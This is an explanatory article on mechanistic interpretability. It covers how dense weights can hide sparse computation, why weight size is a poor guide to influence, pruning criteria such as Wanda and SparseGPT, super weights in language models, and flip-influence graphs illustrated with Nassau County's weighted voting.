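# When dense weights hide sparse computation in neural network circuits

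## What does it mean for dense weights to hide sparse computation?

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds up the results, usually applies a fixed rule to the total, and sends out one number, its activation. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are good. In most networks, every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, and hardly any weight is exactly zero after training, so the weights are dense. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, often suspect that the computation is much sparser, with only a few connections mattering for any given output. Even a network with two hidden units can have both dense weights and sparse computation.

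### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has to carry three numbers through a layer of two units. Each number measures how strongly one property is present in the input (the colour red, a curve, a dog's snout) and is zero when the property is absent. The two activations together mark a point in a plane, and the network gives each property its own direction in that plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

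w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

A direction that stands for one property of the input is a feature. Storing more features than there are dimensions, so that their directions overlap, is superposition. To store an input x = (x₁, x₂, x₃), the network adds up x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃. To get the three numbers back, it takes the dot product of that sum with each of the same three directions and then applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), a rule that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. If W is the matrix whose columns are the three directions, the output is

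x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx)

and WᵀW works out as

```
  1    −0.5  −0.5
−0.5    1    −0.5
−0.5  −0.5    1
```

These nine entries are virtual weights, so no single connection in the network holds any of them. Each is the direct linear effect of one input on one output, calculated by multiplying the matrices between the two. All nine are nonzero, so a wiring diagram drawn from the matrix would have nine lines.

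The input (1, 0, 0) becomes (1, −0.5, −0.5), and the ReLU turns that into (1, 0, 0). The network likewise copies any other input with one active feature, whatever the feature's strength. Copying takes three edges, one from each input to its own output. Those three edges are a circuit, a subset of a network's units and connections that carries out a particular computation. On these inputs, the other six virtual weights produce negative numbers that the ReLU sets to zero.

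Errors appear when more than one feature is active. The input (1, 1, 0) comes out as (0.5, 0.5, 0). With (1, 0.4, 0), the weaker feature vanishes, and with all three at full strength, the directions cancel and the output is zero. How much these errors matter depends on how often they occur. If each feature is independently active 1% of the time, only about 1% of inputs with any active features have more than one. If each is active half the time, more than half of them do.

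The formula is a simplified version of one that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied with a trainable constant, or bias, added before the ReLU. They trained small networks to squeeze made-up features through too few dimensions and recover them. Given five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were always active kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time it stored four, as two pairs of opposites, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon. Their algebra shows why the ReLU matters. In a purely linear network every overlap costs something, and it never pays to store more features than there are dimensions. With a ReLU, a negative overlap is free as long as one feature is active at a time. (Their own worked comparison for three features in two dimensions leaves out the 120-degree arrangement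 and considers only dropping a feature or pairing two as opposites.)

Superposition also works at much larger sizes. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same kind of model on 10,000 equally useful features, about 50 of them active at once. Narrow layers represented some features and ignored others. Above a critical width, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features, every feature got a direction. Their theory puts the average squared overlap between directions at about one over the width, so a layer of 400 units carrying all 10,000 features would have nearly a hundred million off-diagonal virtual weights, typically about a twentieth the size of the diagonal ones.

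Based on results like these, Elhage and colleagues hypothesized that ordinary networks noisily simulate much larger, very sparse networks. They added that it was very unclear how far their toy results would generalize. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) later reinterpreted the model as a copying circuit with WᵀW as its virtual weights. They used the term "interference weights" for entries that come only from overlap, such as the −0.5s.

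### Three meanings of "sparse"

The copying network is sparse in one sense of the word and dense in two others.

In the simplest sense, a network is sparse if few of its parameters are non-zero. Counting them requires no data. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the design behind most language models, with as few as one in 1,000 weights non-zero. About one in four activations was non-zero in these models, so weight sparsity and activation sparsity are different quantities. Gao and colleagues point out that a mixture-of-experts model is dense by the weight count because almost all its weights are non-zero, even though it routes each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks.

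Many people call a model sparse if it uses few of its parts on any one input, as a mixture-of-experts model does. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists among the core assumptions of mechanistic interpretability that a given feature or circuit is active or relevant on only a small fraction of inputs. In the toy model, according to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the network uses a column of W only when that column's feature is active, and removing the other columns barely changes the output. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) uses this idea to test explanations of single weights. A good explanation predicts on which inputs removing the weight does damage and on which it has no effect.

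A network may also have few causal edges over all inputs, meaning that each output depends on only a few inputs, whatever their values. Sparse activity does not guarantee this. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) placed one at the input of a language model block and another at its output. With ordinary autoencoders, both lists were sparse but the dependencies between them were dense. Making the dependencies sparse required a separate penalty during training.

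None of these properties guarantees another, and three small networks are enough to prove it. The copying network uses one column out of three on a single-feature input, but all nine of its virtual weights are non-zero. It also has nine causal edges over all inputs. For example, when feature 1 is already on, turning on feature 2 lowers output 1 from 1 to 0.5. The claim that the network needs three edges therefore depends on which inputs it receives.

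The second network has 1,024 inputs and ten layers. Each unit adds two units from the previous layer, in the crossing pattern of the fast Fourier transform, so only one in 512 possible weights is non-zero. But after ten layers every output depends on every input, which gives more than a million causal edges from inputs to outputs, and when all the inputs are non-zero, every non-zero weight is in use. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) makes the related point that the input-output map runs along multi-step paths that are not apparent in the raw weights.

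The third network reverses this. One layer applies a random rotation to 1,024 activations, and the next rotates them back. The two layers have about two million non-zero weights, all used on a typical input, but together they form only 1,024 causal edges, each of which copies one number.

### Wiring, correlation and influence

Neuroscientists met the same problem earlier and have settled names for its parts. *Brain connectivity* (Sporns, 2007) distinguishes three kinds of connectivity and credits the distinction to the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Structural connectivity is the physical wiring, meaning which neurons or regions are linked and how strongly. *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling* (Friston, Moran and Seth, 2013) defines the other two. Functional connectivity is statistical dependence between the activities of two neural systems, whatever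 its cause, and in the simplest case is a correlation. Effective connectivity is the directed influence that one system exerts over another.

The copying network shows that correlations can suggest connections that have no effect. When each input has exactly one feature active at strength 1, and each feature is active equally often, the nine correlations between inputs and outputs are 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere. These are the same values as in WᵀW, yet the six negative connections do nothing on these inputs. For example, switching on feature 1 from an empty input leaves output 2 at zero. The negative correlations arise because no two features are ever active together in the data, and they match the weights only because of the example's symmetry. If the features are rare and vary independently, these correlations almost disappear even though the weights are unchanged.

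In a sparse network, regions with no direct connection can also have correlated activity. *On nodes and modes in resting state fMRI* (Friston, Kahan and colleagues, 2014) shows that the covariance matrix is proportional to minus the inverse of the effective connectivity matrix when connections are equally strong in both directions, each region receives independent random input, and recording is noiseless. For example, if regions A, B and C are connected in a row, activity in each decays at rate 2, and each connection has strength 1, then A and C have a correlation of one third despite having no direct connection.

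The distinction between functional and effective connectivity is less clear in practice. Transfer entropy measures how much the past of one signal improves the prediction of another. Sporns treats it as a way to estimate effective connectivity, whereas Friston, Moran and Seth class it as directed functional connectivity. Their usage is safer because an unrecorded common cause can improve a prediction even when neither signal influences the other. Estimates from activity can also include too many or too few connections. *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity* (2026) simulated neurons with known wiring and compared the true network with one inferred from activity under a strict threshold. The inferred network was denser than the wiring where axons were shortest and sparser where they averaged 1.5 or 3 millimetres.

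All three kinds of connectivity carry over to artificial networks. The weights are the structural connectivity. Functional connectivity is the statistical dependence between activations over some set of inputs. *Artificial Structure Function Search* (Illeperuma, Pina and colleagues, 2026) measured it as the similarity of units' activations across samples and used it to choose which units to prune. To measure effective connectivity, an experimenter intervenes by setting an activation or a weight to a chosen value and records what changes downstream. Effective connectivity usually has to be estimated in a brain, but in an artificial network an experimenter can read every weight, record every activation and overwrite any of them.

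The answer still depends on the state of the network. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) defines the effective connectivity of a network model as the derivative of each unit's next activation with respect to each unit's current activation. It averages these derivatives over 11 states because a unit near its maximum or minimum activation barely responds to any input. The derivatives in the copying network also depend on its state. When feature 1 is on, the derivative of output 2 with respect to feature 1 is zero if feature 2 is off and −0.5 if feature 2 is fully on.

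The analogy with brains fails in one respect, because a brain's wiring diagram rules out most direct connections, while the weight matrix of a dense artificial network rules out almost none. Sporns describes structural brain networks as sparse and functional ones as full.

### Two ways to find the connections that matter

Weight-based reading means inferring what a network computes from its parameters, either without running it or with little data. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared reading language models this way to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped it might explain known safety problems and perhaps anticipate those of models not yet built.

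Their method relies on the residual stream. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running total for each one. Every layer reads from this total, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. Because the stream only adds, the direct effect of an early layer on a later one is again a product of matrices, called a virtual weight. The stream also has no preferred axes, so rotating it along with all the matrices that read from it and write to it doesn't change the model's behavior. A single raw weight in these matrices therefore means little until the matrices are multiplied together to give virtual weights.

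Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the weights of a transformer with one layer of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. This turned each head into two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The first shows how strongly the current token attends to a given earlier token, and the second shows which next tokens become more likely as a result. If a head uses these tables to favour both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Researchers can predict this mistake from the weights for any text in which the head attends from "in" or "at" back to "keep", without first finding an example. The goal of this programme is a description that holds for every input.

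They acknowledged several difficulties. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one such table has about 2.5 billion entries. A head may have a weight of zero merely because another head already performs the same function. The models also lacked MLP layers, the blocks of ordinary units between a real transformer's attention layers. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) still pursue the same aim in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which starts from the question of what structure a network's parameters learn.

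It can be hard to tell whether someone has read a network's weights or guessed. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of small image classifiers as plain text, with no way to run them. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures in ten classes, the model named the dataset and found the pattern in the last layer that separates vehicles from animals. When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, the model still found the two groups but was wrong about every pair of classes it interpreted, apparently because it assumed the usual order. Its best guess for a network with scrambled weights was also CIFAR-10. These were mostly single runs of one model, so they don't show what a reader with better tools could do.

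Interventions avoid this problem because they test causation directly. Ablation removes a unit, a weight or a larger component by replacing it with zero, its average or a value from another input. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from a run on another input. If the output changes, the part affected it in that run, regardless of how its weights look. But the result covers only the inputs tested. Farnik and colleagues describe this kind of circuit search as starting from a task, defined by a dataset and a score, and nobody can work through every task a language model performs. Olah and colleagues similarly distinguish explaining a model's behaviour on one example from analysing its circuits globally, and they suspect that interference weights are the main obstacle to global analysis.

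An experimenter who tested the copying network only on single-feature inputs would correctly find three edges but would not learn that two features come out at half strength when they are active together. Someone with only WᵀW could easily calculate the halving, but would need to know the data to tell whether it ever happens.

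## Why can a large weight matter little and a small one a lot?

A weight's effect depends not only on its size but also on the other weights along its path, how large its input usually is, whether another input cancels it and, in an attention head, which other tokens are in the text. Thresholds, random weights left over from before training, and interference between overlapping features can also make size a poor guide to influence. The simplest way to interpret a network from its weights ignores all this and treats large weights as important and small ones as noise. Magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights to make a network more efficient, relies on the same idea. It often works, although a line or two of arithmetic is enough to design a network where it fails.

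### Scale

A ReLU unit without a bias, with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1, passes on any positive input unchanged. If we multiply the incoming weight by 100 and divide the outgoing weight by 100, the activation becomes 100 times larger, but the output stays the same for every input because ReLU(100x) = 100·ReLU(x). If the unit has a bias, we must multiply that by 100 as well. *Path-SGD* (2015) defines this rescaling for any unit in a ReLU network and any positive constant.

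The size of a single weight therefore has no absolute meaning. Rescaling preserves the product of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, as *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) points out. In a deeper network, it preserves the product of the weights along each path from input to output.

Suppose a second unit sits beside the first, with incoming and outgoing weights of 0.2, so that it passes on only 0.04x. Before the rescaling, deleting the smaller of the two outgoing weights removes this minor path. The rescaling leaves the network's function unchanged, but the outgoing weights are now 0.01 and 0.2, so the same rule removes the path that carries x and keeps the one that carries 0.04x. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) proposes ranking weights by the paths they lie on, which gives the same ranking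 before and after the rescaling.

Many recent language models have no plain ReLU units, but most of them allow the same rescaling. Each unit in their MLP layers multiplies two numbers, one of which is just a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. Scaling up the weights in that sum and scaling down the unit's outgoing weights by the same factor doesn't change the model's output.

The inputs to a unit also differ in scale. Suppose that

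y = 10x₁ + 0.5x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are independent, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 2. The first term then has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the second a standard deviation of 1. The second weight is 20 times smaller and contributes 100 times the variance.

According to *Wanda++* (2025), magnitude pruning assumes that inputs have similar magnitudes, an assumption that large language models often violate. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) designed the method in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* around one such violation. Earlier researchers had found that in models with more than roughly six billion parameters, a few activations, always in certain dimensions, are about 100 times larger than the typical one. A small weight that multiplies one of these large activations can affect the output more than a large weight that multiplies an activation in any other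 dimension.

### Cancellation

Now let y = 5x₁ − 5x₂, where both inputs always have the same value x. The output is always zero, so deleting both weights changes nothing, but deleting only one changes the output to 5x or −5x. On these inputs the output depends only on the sum of the two weights, so the pairs (5, −5), (500, −500) and (0, 0) all give zero.

Weight size is misleading here, and so is the obvious experiment of ablating one weight at a time. Removing either connection alone has a large effect, so someone running this experiment will conclude that both matter, even though the network could do without the pair.

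Two inputs are rarely exactly equal, but large weights of opposite sign can still nearly cancel if the inputs are strongly correlated. Suppose the weights are 5 and −5, and the inputs each have variance 1 and are correlated at 0.99. The output then has a variance of 0.5, and deleting either weight raises it to 25.

The same algebra covers input scale and cancellation. Write δ for the list of changes to the weights that feed one unit, and Σ for the matrix of average products of its inputs. The expected squared change in the unit's total is

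δᵀΣδ

The diagonal of Σ holds the average squared size of each input, and the off-diagonal entries describe how the inputs vary together. The weights of this layer alone don't determine Σ, because it depends on the data and on everything the earlier layers do to the data.

### Competition for attention

In attention, a weight's effect can also depend on the scores of other tokens, which δᵀΣδ doesn't describe. A head gives each available token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. A token with score sᵢ gets the share exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). Suppose one token scores 5 and nine others score 0. The first gets 94% of the attention. If the text also contains a token that scores 10, that 94% drops to 0.7%. The weights that produce the first token's score haven't changed, but that token's effect on the output has fallen about 140-fold.

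Adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax output unchanged, so a score of 5 is high or low only relative to the other scores. Elhage and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared scores for different current tokens, and they found no clearly right way to normalise them.

Competition also complicates the attention and next-token tables that "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" derives from each head of a one-layer transformer. The paper combines entries from the two tables into "skip-trigrams", rules such as "if *keep* came earlier and the current token is *in*, make *mind* more likely", and argues that researchers can read these rules directly from the weights. The rules describe the tables correctly, but a one-layer attention model can compute things that no set of skip-trigrams can.

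For example, suppose that a model only ever sees four sentences:

- north June means summer
- north December means winter
- south June means winter
- south December means summer

The model has to predict the last word from the first three. Each skip-trigram adds a fixed amount of evidence for "summer" over "winter". These amounts are n, s, j and d for the four possible earlier words, and b is the amount "means" contributes. Getting the two summer sentences right requires n + j + b > 0 and s + d + b > 0, so n + s + j + d + 2b must be positive. The two winter sentences require n + d + b < 0 and s + j + b < 0, so the same sum must also be negative, and therefore no choice of values gets all four sentences right.

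Two attention heads can work out the season from a hemisphere and a month. In one head, "south" scores 10 and writes nothing to the output, "June" and "December" score 0 and write "summer" and "winter", and all other words score −10. If the sentence begins with "north", the month gets nearly all the attention and the head writes the correct northern season. If it begins with "south", that word gets nearly all the attention and the month gets only about one part in 22,000. The other head swaps the roles of "north" and "south" and writes the opposite season for each month.

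The tables for one head now hold the rule "June … means → summer", and the tables for the other hold "June … means → winter", both at full strength. A word that appears in neither rule determines which one applies.

Even so, the tables and the softmax formula together determine the output exactly, so anyone with the whole text can work out which token wins. But reading the table entries one at a time doesn't work, because the attention shares depend on every available token, as Elhage and colleagues mentioned in a footnote. They also observed that the output becomes a linear function of the tokens if the shares are recorded from a real run and held fixed. A reader also can't tell from the weights which tokens tend to occur together, and therefore which rules are usually blocked.

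### What would it cost to remove a weight?

Researchers who prune networks have spent decades looking for something better than size. *Optimal Brain Damage*, which Yann LeCun and colleagues published in 1989, estimates how much the training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) would rise without each weight. For small changes δᵢ to the weights, the change in the loss is roughly

ΔL ≈ Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢ hᵢᵢδᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ

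where the g's are the slopes of the loss and the h's are its curvatures. At the end of training the slopes should be close to zero, so the first term drops out. The method also ignores the last term, which covers pairs of weights. Deleting weight wᵢ means setting δᵢ = −wᵢ, and that leaves a score, or saliency, of

sᵢ = ½ hᵢᵢwᵢ²

Ranking weights by this score gives the same order as ranking them by size only if the curvature is about equal for all of them. The approximation has two obvious weaknesses. It drops the term that accounts for cancellation, and it assumes small changes, but deleting a large weight isn't a small change.

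Curvatures of the whole loss are expensive to estimate in a model with billions of weights. Sun and colleagues instead looked at one layer at a time and asked how much a deletion changes that layer's output. Their method, Wanda, gives the weight from input j to output i the score

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the square root of the summed squares of input j over some sample text. They showed that this is close to *Optimal Brain Damage* applied to a single layer, because the curvature of the layer's squared error is proportional to ‖Xⱼ‖². In the earlier example with weights of 10 and 0.5, the scores come out in the ratio 0.1 to 1, which is the right order.

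Wanda also handles rescaling. It compares a weight only with others that feed the same unit, so multiplying all of a unit's incoming weights by 100 doesn't change their ranking. Dividing the unit's outgoing weights by 100 to compensate doesn't change their scores, because their inputs are 100 times larger. But Wanda can't detect cancellation, and its scores don't reflect whether any later layer uses the output being preserved.

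SparseGPT needs more computation, but it accounts for correlations between pairs of inputs and adjusts the surviving weights after each deletion. For the two inputs with a correlation of 0.99, deleting the weight of 5 and leaving the other alone causes an average squared error of 25. Moving the other weight from −5 to −0.05 at the same time reduces the error to about 0.5.

Sun and colleagues compared the three methods on LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, by deleting half the weights in its linear layers without retraining. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The intact model scored 5.68. Magnitude pruning raised this to 17.29, Wanda to 7.26 and SparseGPT to 7.22. Wanda still reached 7.66 when it used only a single sample of text to measure the inputs.

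Another experiment suggests that magnitude pruning did poorly mainly because it compared weights whose inputs were on different scales. When each weight was compared only with others applied to the same input, magnitude pruning improved from 17.29 to 8.86. Input size is constant within such a group, so all three methods rank its weights in the same order.

Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, describe all three methods as ways to keep δᵀΣδ small across a layer. Magnitude pruning replaces Σ with the identity matrix, Wanda uses only its diagonal, and SparseGPT uses the full matrix approximately. They then pruned half the weights of four language models and checked whether sparse autoencoders trained on the original activations still worked. On Gemma-2-2B, the autoencoders' mean squared error rose from 5.26 before pruning to 10.44 after magnitude pruning,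 5.47 after Wanda and 6.47 after SparseGPT.

Magnitude pruning did the most damage, as the formula predicts, but Wanda beat SparseGPT on this measure and several others, which the formula doesn't predict. One likely reason is that errors build up from layer to layer. The middle layers of Gemma-2-2B had the smallest error of their own but were damaged the most, which Gupte and colleagues attribute to disturbances from earlier layers. A criterion that considers only one layer can't account for those disturbances.

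They also found that some measures can understate the damage from pruning. In the middle layers, magnitude pruning lowered a score for how well the autoencoder preserved the model's predictions only from 0.99 to 0.96. But a score for how selectively ablating one concept's features affected that concept fell from 0.042 to 0.009.

### A single weight that wrecks a language model

A single weight can matter more than thousands of others, including some larger ones. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of LLaMA-7B's weights to zero. Perplexity rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and average accuracy on seven standard tests fell from 70% to 35%, close to guessing. When they kept that weight and instead deleted 7,000 of the largest other weights, some of them larger than it, perplexity rose only to 6.08 and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

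Yu and colleagues call such a parameter a super weight. They found between one and six in each of the models they list, always in the matrix that maps an MLP layer's activations back to the residual stream, and mostly in early layers. In LLaMA-7B, one unit in an early MLP layer has an unusually large activation. The super weight multiplies this activation and adds the enormous result to a single dimension of the residual stream. Later layers only add to the stream, so the enormous value persists at the same size through the rest of the model, whatever the prompt. Deleting the super weight shrinks that value by 75%.

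Without the super weight, the model shifts its predictions towards common function words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact LLaMA-7B predicts "cold" with a probability of 81%, but with the weight removed, its top prediction is "the", at 9%. Losing the giant activation explains only part of the damage. When Yu and colleagues deleted the weight but restored the activation where it first appears, they recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy.

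A super weight is a large weight that multiplies an even more unusual input, and it takes both to make the product so large. Yu and colleagues find super weights by running the model once on any prompt and looking for a layer with a spike in both its inputs and its outputs. The position of the input spike gives the weight's column, and the position of the output spike gives its row. They call the method data-free, and it needs no dataset, but it does require running the network.

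Super weights can't be identified by size alone. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the published super weights in five models and confirmed that each one collapses. OLMo-1B's perplexity rose from 13 to almost 48,000. In five other models, they zeroed the two largest weights in the same type of matrix, and perplexity barely changed. Qwen2.5-1.5B's stayed at 12.21, even though its largest weights are larger than OLMo-1B's (1.20 against 0.83).

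The five unaffected models show that a model's largest weights can be entirely dispensable. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that super weights are not universal, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They never searched those five models for activation spikes, so the models may well have super weights that are not their largest weights.

A super weight probably supplies a constant that the rest of the model depends on. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes the massive activations it produces as similar to bias terms, with magnitudes that are stable across inputs. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) recounts earlier work in which models with explicit, trainable attention biases never formed them. Removing the weight ruins the model's output on every input, but a researcher learns little from this about how the model completes "Winter is" with "cold".

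Other weights can sometimes take over the function of an important one. In *Superweight Surgery*, a researcher deleted the super weight from OLMo-1B and trained a small patch to one row of the matrix. The patch recovered about 93% of the lost performance by spreading the work over other connections, without relearning the missing weight. Ablating a weight can therefore establish that the network currently depends on it, but not that it is irreplaceable.

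### When is size a fair guide?

Despite these failures, magnitude pruning often works well. Subramanian and colleagues cite earlier work that removed 30 to 50% of the weights of pretrained transformers by size, without retraining, before performance dropped sharply. *Effective Model Pruning* (2025) tested seven LLaMA and LLaMA-2 models using a method that determines how many weights to delete. It removed about 37% by size on average, and the models stayed within roughly one point of perplexity and 1% accuracy of the originals. The paper attributes the usual failures to the fixed 50% target, not to ranking weights by size. This gives the ranking too much credit, since deleting fewer weights would help any ranking, and Wanda does far better than magnitude pruning at the same 50%. Still, a good share of the smallest weights in these models can be removed with little loss in performance.

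The formula of Gupte and colleagues implies that magnitude pruning minimises the true error when Σ is proportional to the identity matrix, meaning that the inputs all have the same average squared size and don't tend to rise and fall together. Some kinds of normalisation, such as the batch normalisation common in image classifiers, bring a network closer to this condition by rescaling each channel separately. The normalisation in most language models instead divides a token's whole vector by a single number, so an input that was 100 times larger than its neighbours stays 100 times larger.

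Weight decay also helps, because it adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which discourages weights larger than necessary to compute the function. The squared weights of a ReLU unit with weights of 1 and 1 sum to 2, while those of the rescaled version with 100 and 0.01 sum to about 10,000 for the same function. Among such rescalings of a unit, the penalty is smallest when the incoming and outgoing weights are equal in overall size. For the cancelling pair (5, −5), the squared weights sum to 50, compared with 0 for the pair (0, 0), so decay pulls the pair towards zero.

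It even corrects the example with unequal inputs. For a linear unit with independent inputs that average zero, training with a squared error and a penalty of λw² settles at

w = σ²w* / (σ² + λ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the input and w* is the weight that training would choose without the penalty. With λ = 0.01, the weight of 10 on the tiny input shrinks to 0.1, while the weight of 0.5 on the large input barely moves. Size now puts the two in the right order.

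Developers of large language models routinely use weight decay, but input scale still makes a big difference to how well those models perform after pruning. Weight decay may even cause some of the problem, since *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* attributes the growth of massive activations to it.

Removing the smallest weights harms larger models less. After Sun and colleagues pruned half the weights of LLaMA-65B by size, its perplexity was 5.90, compared with 4.57 with Wanda and 3.56 for the intact model. The gap is much smaller than in the 7B version.

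Retraining narrows the gap further. In *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025) deleted two of every four consecutive weights in models of up to 72 billion parameters. They then adjusted the remaining weights, one transformer block at a time, until each block's output resembled the original block's. The perplexities below are for the Qwen-2.5 family, before and after the adjustment.

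| Model size | Magnitude, before | Magnitude, after | Wanda, before | Wanda, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 21,018 | 31.35 | 65.86 | 20.48 |
| 7B | 5,975 | 10.18 | 15.98 | 9.60 |
| 32B | 38.34 | 6.31 | 37.52 | 6.50 |
| 72B | 226.30 | 5.93 | 5.99 | 5.86 |

After adjustment, the choice of method still matters a great deal in the smallest model but hardly at all at 32 and 72 billion parameters. Wagner and colleagues suggest that sophisticated criteria had an advantage partly because they compensated for the missing adjustment step.

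An engineer who can adjust the remaining weights after pruning may reasonably delete weights by size, but someone who wants to know which connections the original model used should be more careful. Magnitude pruning badly broke the 72-billion-parameter model, which worked again only after the surviving weights changed to make up for the missing ones. This shows that a network with half the connections can do the work, but not how the dense network did it.

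## What does flipping one unit at a time reveal?

Flipping a unit shows which other units depend on it in one particular state of the network. Repeating the test over many states gives a graph of influences, which can have far fewer edges than the weight matrix. The method is simplest when every unit has only two values, such as on and off. Let s be the state of the whole network, s⁽ⁱ⁾ the same state with unit i flipped, and fⱼ(s) the value of unit j one step later. The flip influence of i on j is

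I(i → j) = P[ fⱼ(s) ≠ fⱼ(s⁽ⁱ⁾) ]

where the probability is taken over a stated set of states.

To build the graph, an experimenter first records states while the network does its usual work. Starting from each recorded state, they flip only unit 1, run the network for one step and note which units differ from the unflipped run. They then restore unit 1 and repeat the test with each of the other units. The share of states in which flipping unit i changes unit j estimates the influence of i on j. The experimenter draws an arrow from i to j if that influence is above a chosen cutoff.

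The effect of a flip after a single step can be calculated without rerunning the network. If units take the values +1 and −1, flipping one shifts the total input of each unit it feeds by twice the weight between them, as *Transient chaotic dimensionality expansion by recurrent networks* (2020) explains. The receiving unit changes only if this shift pushes its total input across its threshold. A weight's influence therefore depends on how close the receiving unit's total input usually is to the threshold, which can't be determined from the weight alone.

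In a deterministic network, even one observed change proves an influence, so sampling too few states can miss edges but cannot add false ones. An influence of 1/16 goes unnoticed in 50 independent states about 4% of the time. Consecutive states of a recurrent network tend to be similar, so they provide less evidence. If the network has random noise, both runs should use the same random numbers. Otherwise some units will differ for reasons unrelated to the flip, and the cutoff must be above that background rate.

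A high cutoff can make dense computation look sparse. Suppose a unit takes a majority vote among 1,001 equally weighted inputs, each on or off at random. Each input has an influence of about 2.5%, so a cutoff of 5% would exclude every input, even though the unit depends equally on all of them.

The quantity in a "flip-influence graph" has established names, though the graph's own name is not a settled term. In the analysis of Boolean functions, which turn on-off inputs into an on-off output, the quantity is called the influence of a variable. *Boolean PCSPs through the lens of Fourier Analysis* (2026) defines it for any chosen distribution of inputs. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) calls the sum of all the inputs' influences the total influence, or average sensitivity. In voting theory, the same quantity is the Banzhaf measure, the probability that one member's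 vote decides the outcome if all the others toss coins. *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor* (de Raaij, Duchin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the better-known Banzhaf index rescales these probabilities to add up to 1.

### Six inputs and a threshold

Suppose a unit has six on-off inputs with weights 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1, and fires when the weights of its active inputs add up to at least 16. Any two of the first three inputs are enough to make it fire, but one is not, even with the last three all active, because 9 + 3 + 1 + 1 is only 14. The unit therefore computes a majority vote among the first three inputs, and the other three never affect its output.

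Flipping the first input changes the output whenever the second and third disagree, which is half the time if all 64 input patterns are equally likely. The same reasoning applies to the second and third inputs, so the six influences are 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 and 0. The input with weight 7 has as much influence as an input with weight 9, and the input with weight 3 has none.

Now raise the threshold to 17. The two 9s are still enough together, but a 9 and the 7 need help from at least one small input. To find the influence of the first 9, consider the 32 possible patterns of the other five inputs:

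- In 16 patterns the second 9 is on. The unit fires without the first 9 only if the 7 and at least one small input are also on, which happens in seven of these patterns. The first 9 decides the output in the other nine.
- In the other 16, the second 9 is off. The first 9 decides the output only if the 7 and at least one small input are on, which again happens in seven patterns.

That makes 16 patterns out of 32, so the influence of the first 9 is still 1/2. Flipping the 7 changes the output when exactly one 9 and at least one small input are on, which happens in 14 of its 32 patterns. Flipping a small input changes the output only when exactly one 9 is on, the 7 is on and the other two small inputs are off, which happens in two patterns. The influences are now 1/2, 1/2, 7/16, 1/16, 1/16 and 1/16.

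The graph now has six edges instead of three, although no weight has changed. The weight of 3 counts exactly as much as a weight of 1. A reader could work out both facts from the weights and the threshold without running the unit, but not from the weights alone.

These weights come from the board of supervisors of Nassau County, New York, which had used weighted voting since 1917, according to Judge Spatt (1993) in *Jackson v. Nassau County Bd. of Sup'rs*. Two supervisors from the town of Hempstead had nine votes each, North Hempstead had seven, Oyster Bay three, and the cities of Glen Cove and Long Beach one each. In his 1965 article "Weighted Voting Doesn't Work", the lawyer John Banzhaf argued that the number of votes a member has is a poor measure of their power. By his reckoning, a motion needed 16 of the 30 votes, so the three smallest members could never change a result. Two years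 later, New York's highest court adopted his standard, ruling that a member's chance of casting the decisive vote should roughly match the share of the population they represented.

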